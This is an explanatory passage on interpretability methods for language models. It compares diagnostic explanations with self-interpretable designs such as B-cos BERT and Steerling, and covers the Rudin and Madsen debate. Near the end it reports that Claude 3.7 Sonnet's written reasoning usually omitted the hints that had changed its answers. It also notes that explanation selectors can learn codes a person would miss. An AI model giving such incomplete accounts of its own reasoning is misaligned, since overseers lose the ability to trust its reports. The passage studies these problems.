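The conversion lowered accuracy by about one point on two tasks and by 4.2 points on movie reviews. Twenty extra rounds of pretraining on unlabelled text narrowed the gap on movie reviews to 2.3 points. The conversion also strengthened a bias towards labelling posts containing the word "black" as toxic. In the test set, 49% of these posts carried a toxic label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, B-cos BERT to 57%, and a version with B set to 2.5 to 74%. However, the conversion also made explanations clearer, which makes such a bias easier to notice. The experiments cover only small classifiers and don't compare B-cos with other self-interpretable designs.

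### Predicting and correcting a model

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. In Sun's version of this test, a second network makes the predictions instead of a person. One copy learns to predict the original model's outputs from the texts alone. Another copy also receives the words that an explanation method ranks highest, and the difference between the two copies' F1 scores on new texts measures how much the explanation helps. Sun leaves out explanations written as sentences because they can reveal the model's output. A selection of words can reveal it too, for example if selecting a comma comes to mean "positive". A network trained on thousands of examples could learn such a code, though a person would miss it.

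*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested its title question with 28 student volunteers, only two of whom knew explainable AI in depth. The explanations came from language models that justified a yes-or-no answer either before or after giving it. Asking people to predict the model is a better test of an explanation than measuring how well they do their own jobs with it, because people can learn from a worthless explanation when to trust a model without learning how it works, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with their example of an imaginary highlighter.

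Neither approach has been consistently better for correcting models. On medical triage, editing the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than editing random ones, while steering an ordinary Qwen model had some success. On gender bias, removing one of a Backpack's built-in senses helped far more than removing a gender direction from an ordinary transformer's embeddings. These experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the approaches, but the triage result shows that a part can have a readable name without being a useful place to intervene.

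### Working with the models that exist

One argument for diagnosing models is practical. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), companies use diagnostic explanations even for insurance and loan decisions because they usually lack the expertise to build an interpretable model of their own. They can choose between a basic model, such as a decision tree, and a pretrained language model that performs far better. Most choose the general-purpose model first and think about explanations later.

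Diagnosis is also the only option for anyone studying the most capable language models, since self-interpretable models are far less capable. Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers that use or support the approach of finding the components behind a behaviour in an existing model and then editing them to make the model safer, more capable or more efficient. The number of papers shows that there is demand for this approach, but it doesn't show how well the edits work.

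Diagnosis can also reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. Fairness statistics require a list of attributes to check, and the law often restricts collecting the sensitive ones. Word scores can draw attention to "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" on a résumé even when the data has no column for gender. Some biases wouldn't be on any list. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite an investigation of automated hiring which found that a hospital was accepting only candidates with programming experience for jobs that involved entering patient data. Another system rejected applicants for a clerk's position who hadn't mentioned floor-buffing.

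A concept library written in advance would probably have no entry for floor-buffing. Steerling's unnamed concepts could represent it, but someone would have to discover that afterwards through diagnosis. A select-then-predict model might well show the word. Diagnosis therefore has an advantage over designs with a fixed list of concepts, but not over every self-interpretable design.

Rudin replies that common practice among companies does not justify opaque models. A company can profit from a secret model and face no consequences when a typing error keeps someone in prison. Rudin considers two remedies. Governments could forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or at least make companies report how well interpretable models perform on the task. Rudin admits that building these models takes expertise and heavy computation,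 but thinks it worth the effort when mistakes are serious. For text, either rule would have the most effect on narrow tasks such as sorting applications, where a small classifier might match a large language model, but neither would help with a general assistant that has no interpretable equal.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues say that interpretable models could be used for critical decisions, and diagnostic methods where researchers can check the result by experiment. In drug discovery, for example, a doubtful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

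### Proposals for a third route

The same paper finds few successes on either side and calls for new approaches. The three it discusses all keep a general-purpose network but change what the network learns.

One approach is to train the model until an outside explanation method becomes faithful to it. For example, a separate program picks out the important words, and the model learns to rely on them. But if the two are trained together, the program can learn to encode the answer in its choice of words, just as a selector can. FRESH is similar, but it trains its parts separately to reduce this risk.

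Another approach is to build a model whose explanations anyone can check. Developers mask random words during fine-tuning, then search for the explanation that scores best when words are masked. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing either model's architecture. The search is slow because the number of possible word sets doubles with each added word. The extra training also must not make the model less accurate.

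The remaining approach asks the model to explain itself in words. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this dangerous because training on explanations that people write or rate rewards whatever convinces people. The researchers knew of no way to make such explanations faithful. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning still usually left out the hints that had changed its answers.

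What counts as inherently interpretable has since changed. Andreas Madsen also co-wrote the Guide Labs paper, which counts a model trained on masked text as inherently interpretable for questions about input words. In 2024 such a model belonged to a third paradigm. Under either classification, it can have an ordinary architecture with no readable layer, and people still explain its output by removing words from the trained model's input and observing how the output changes.
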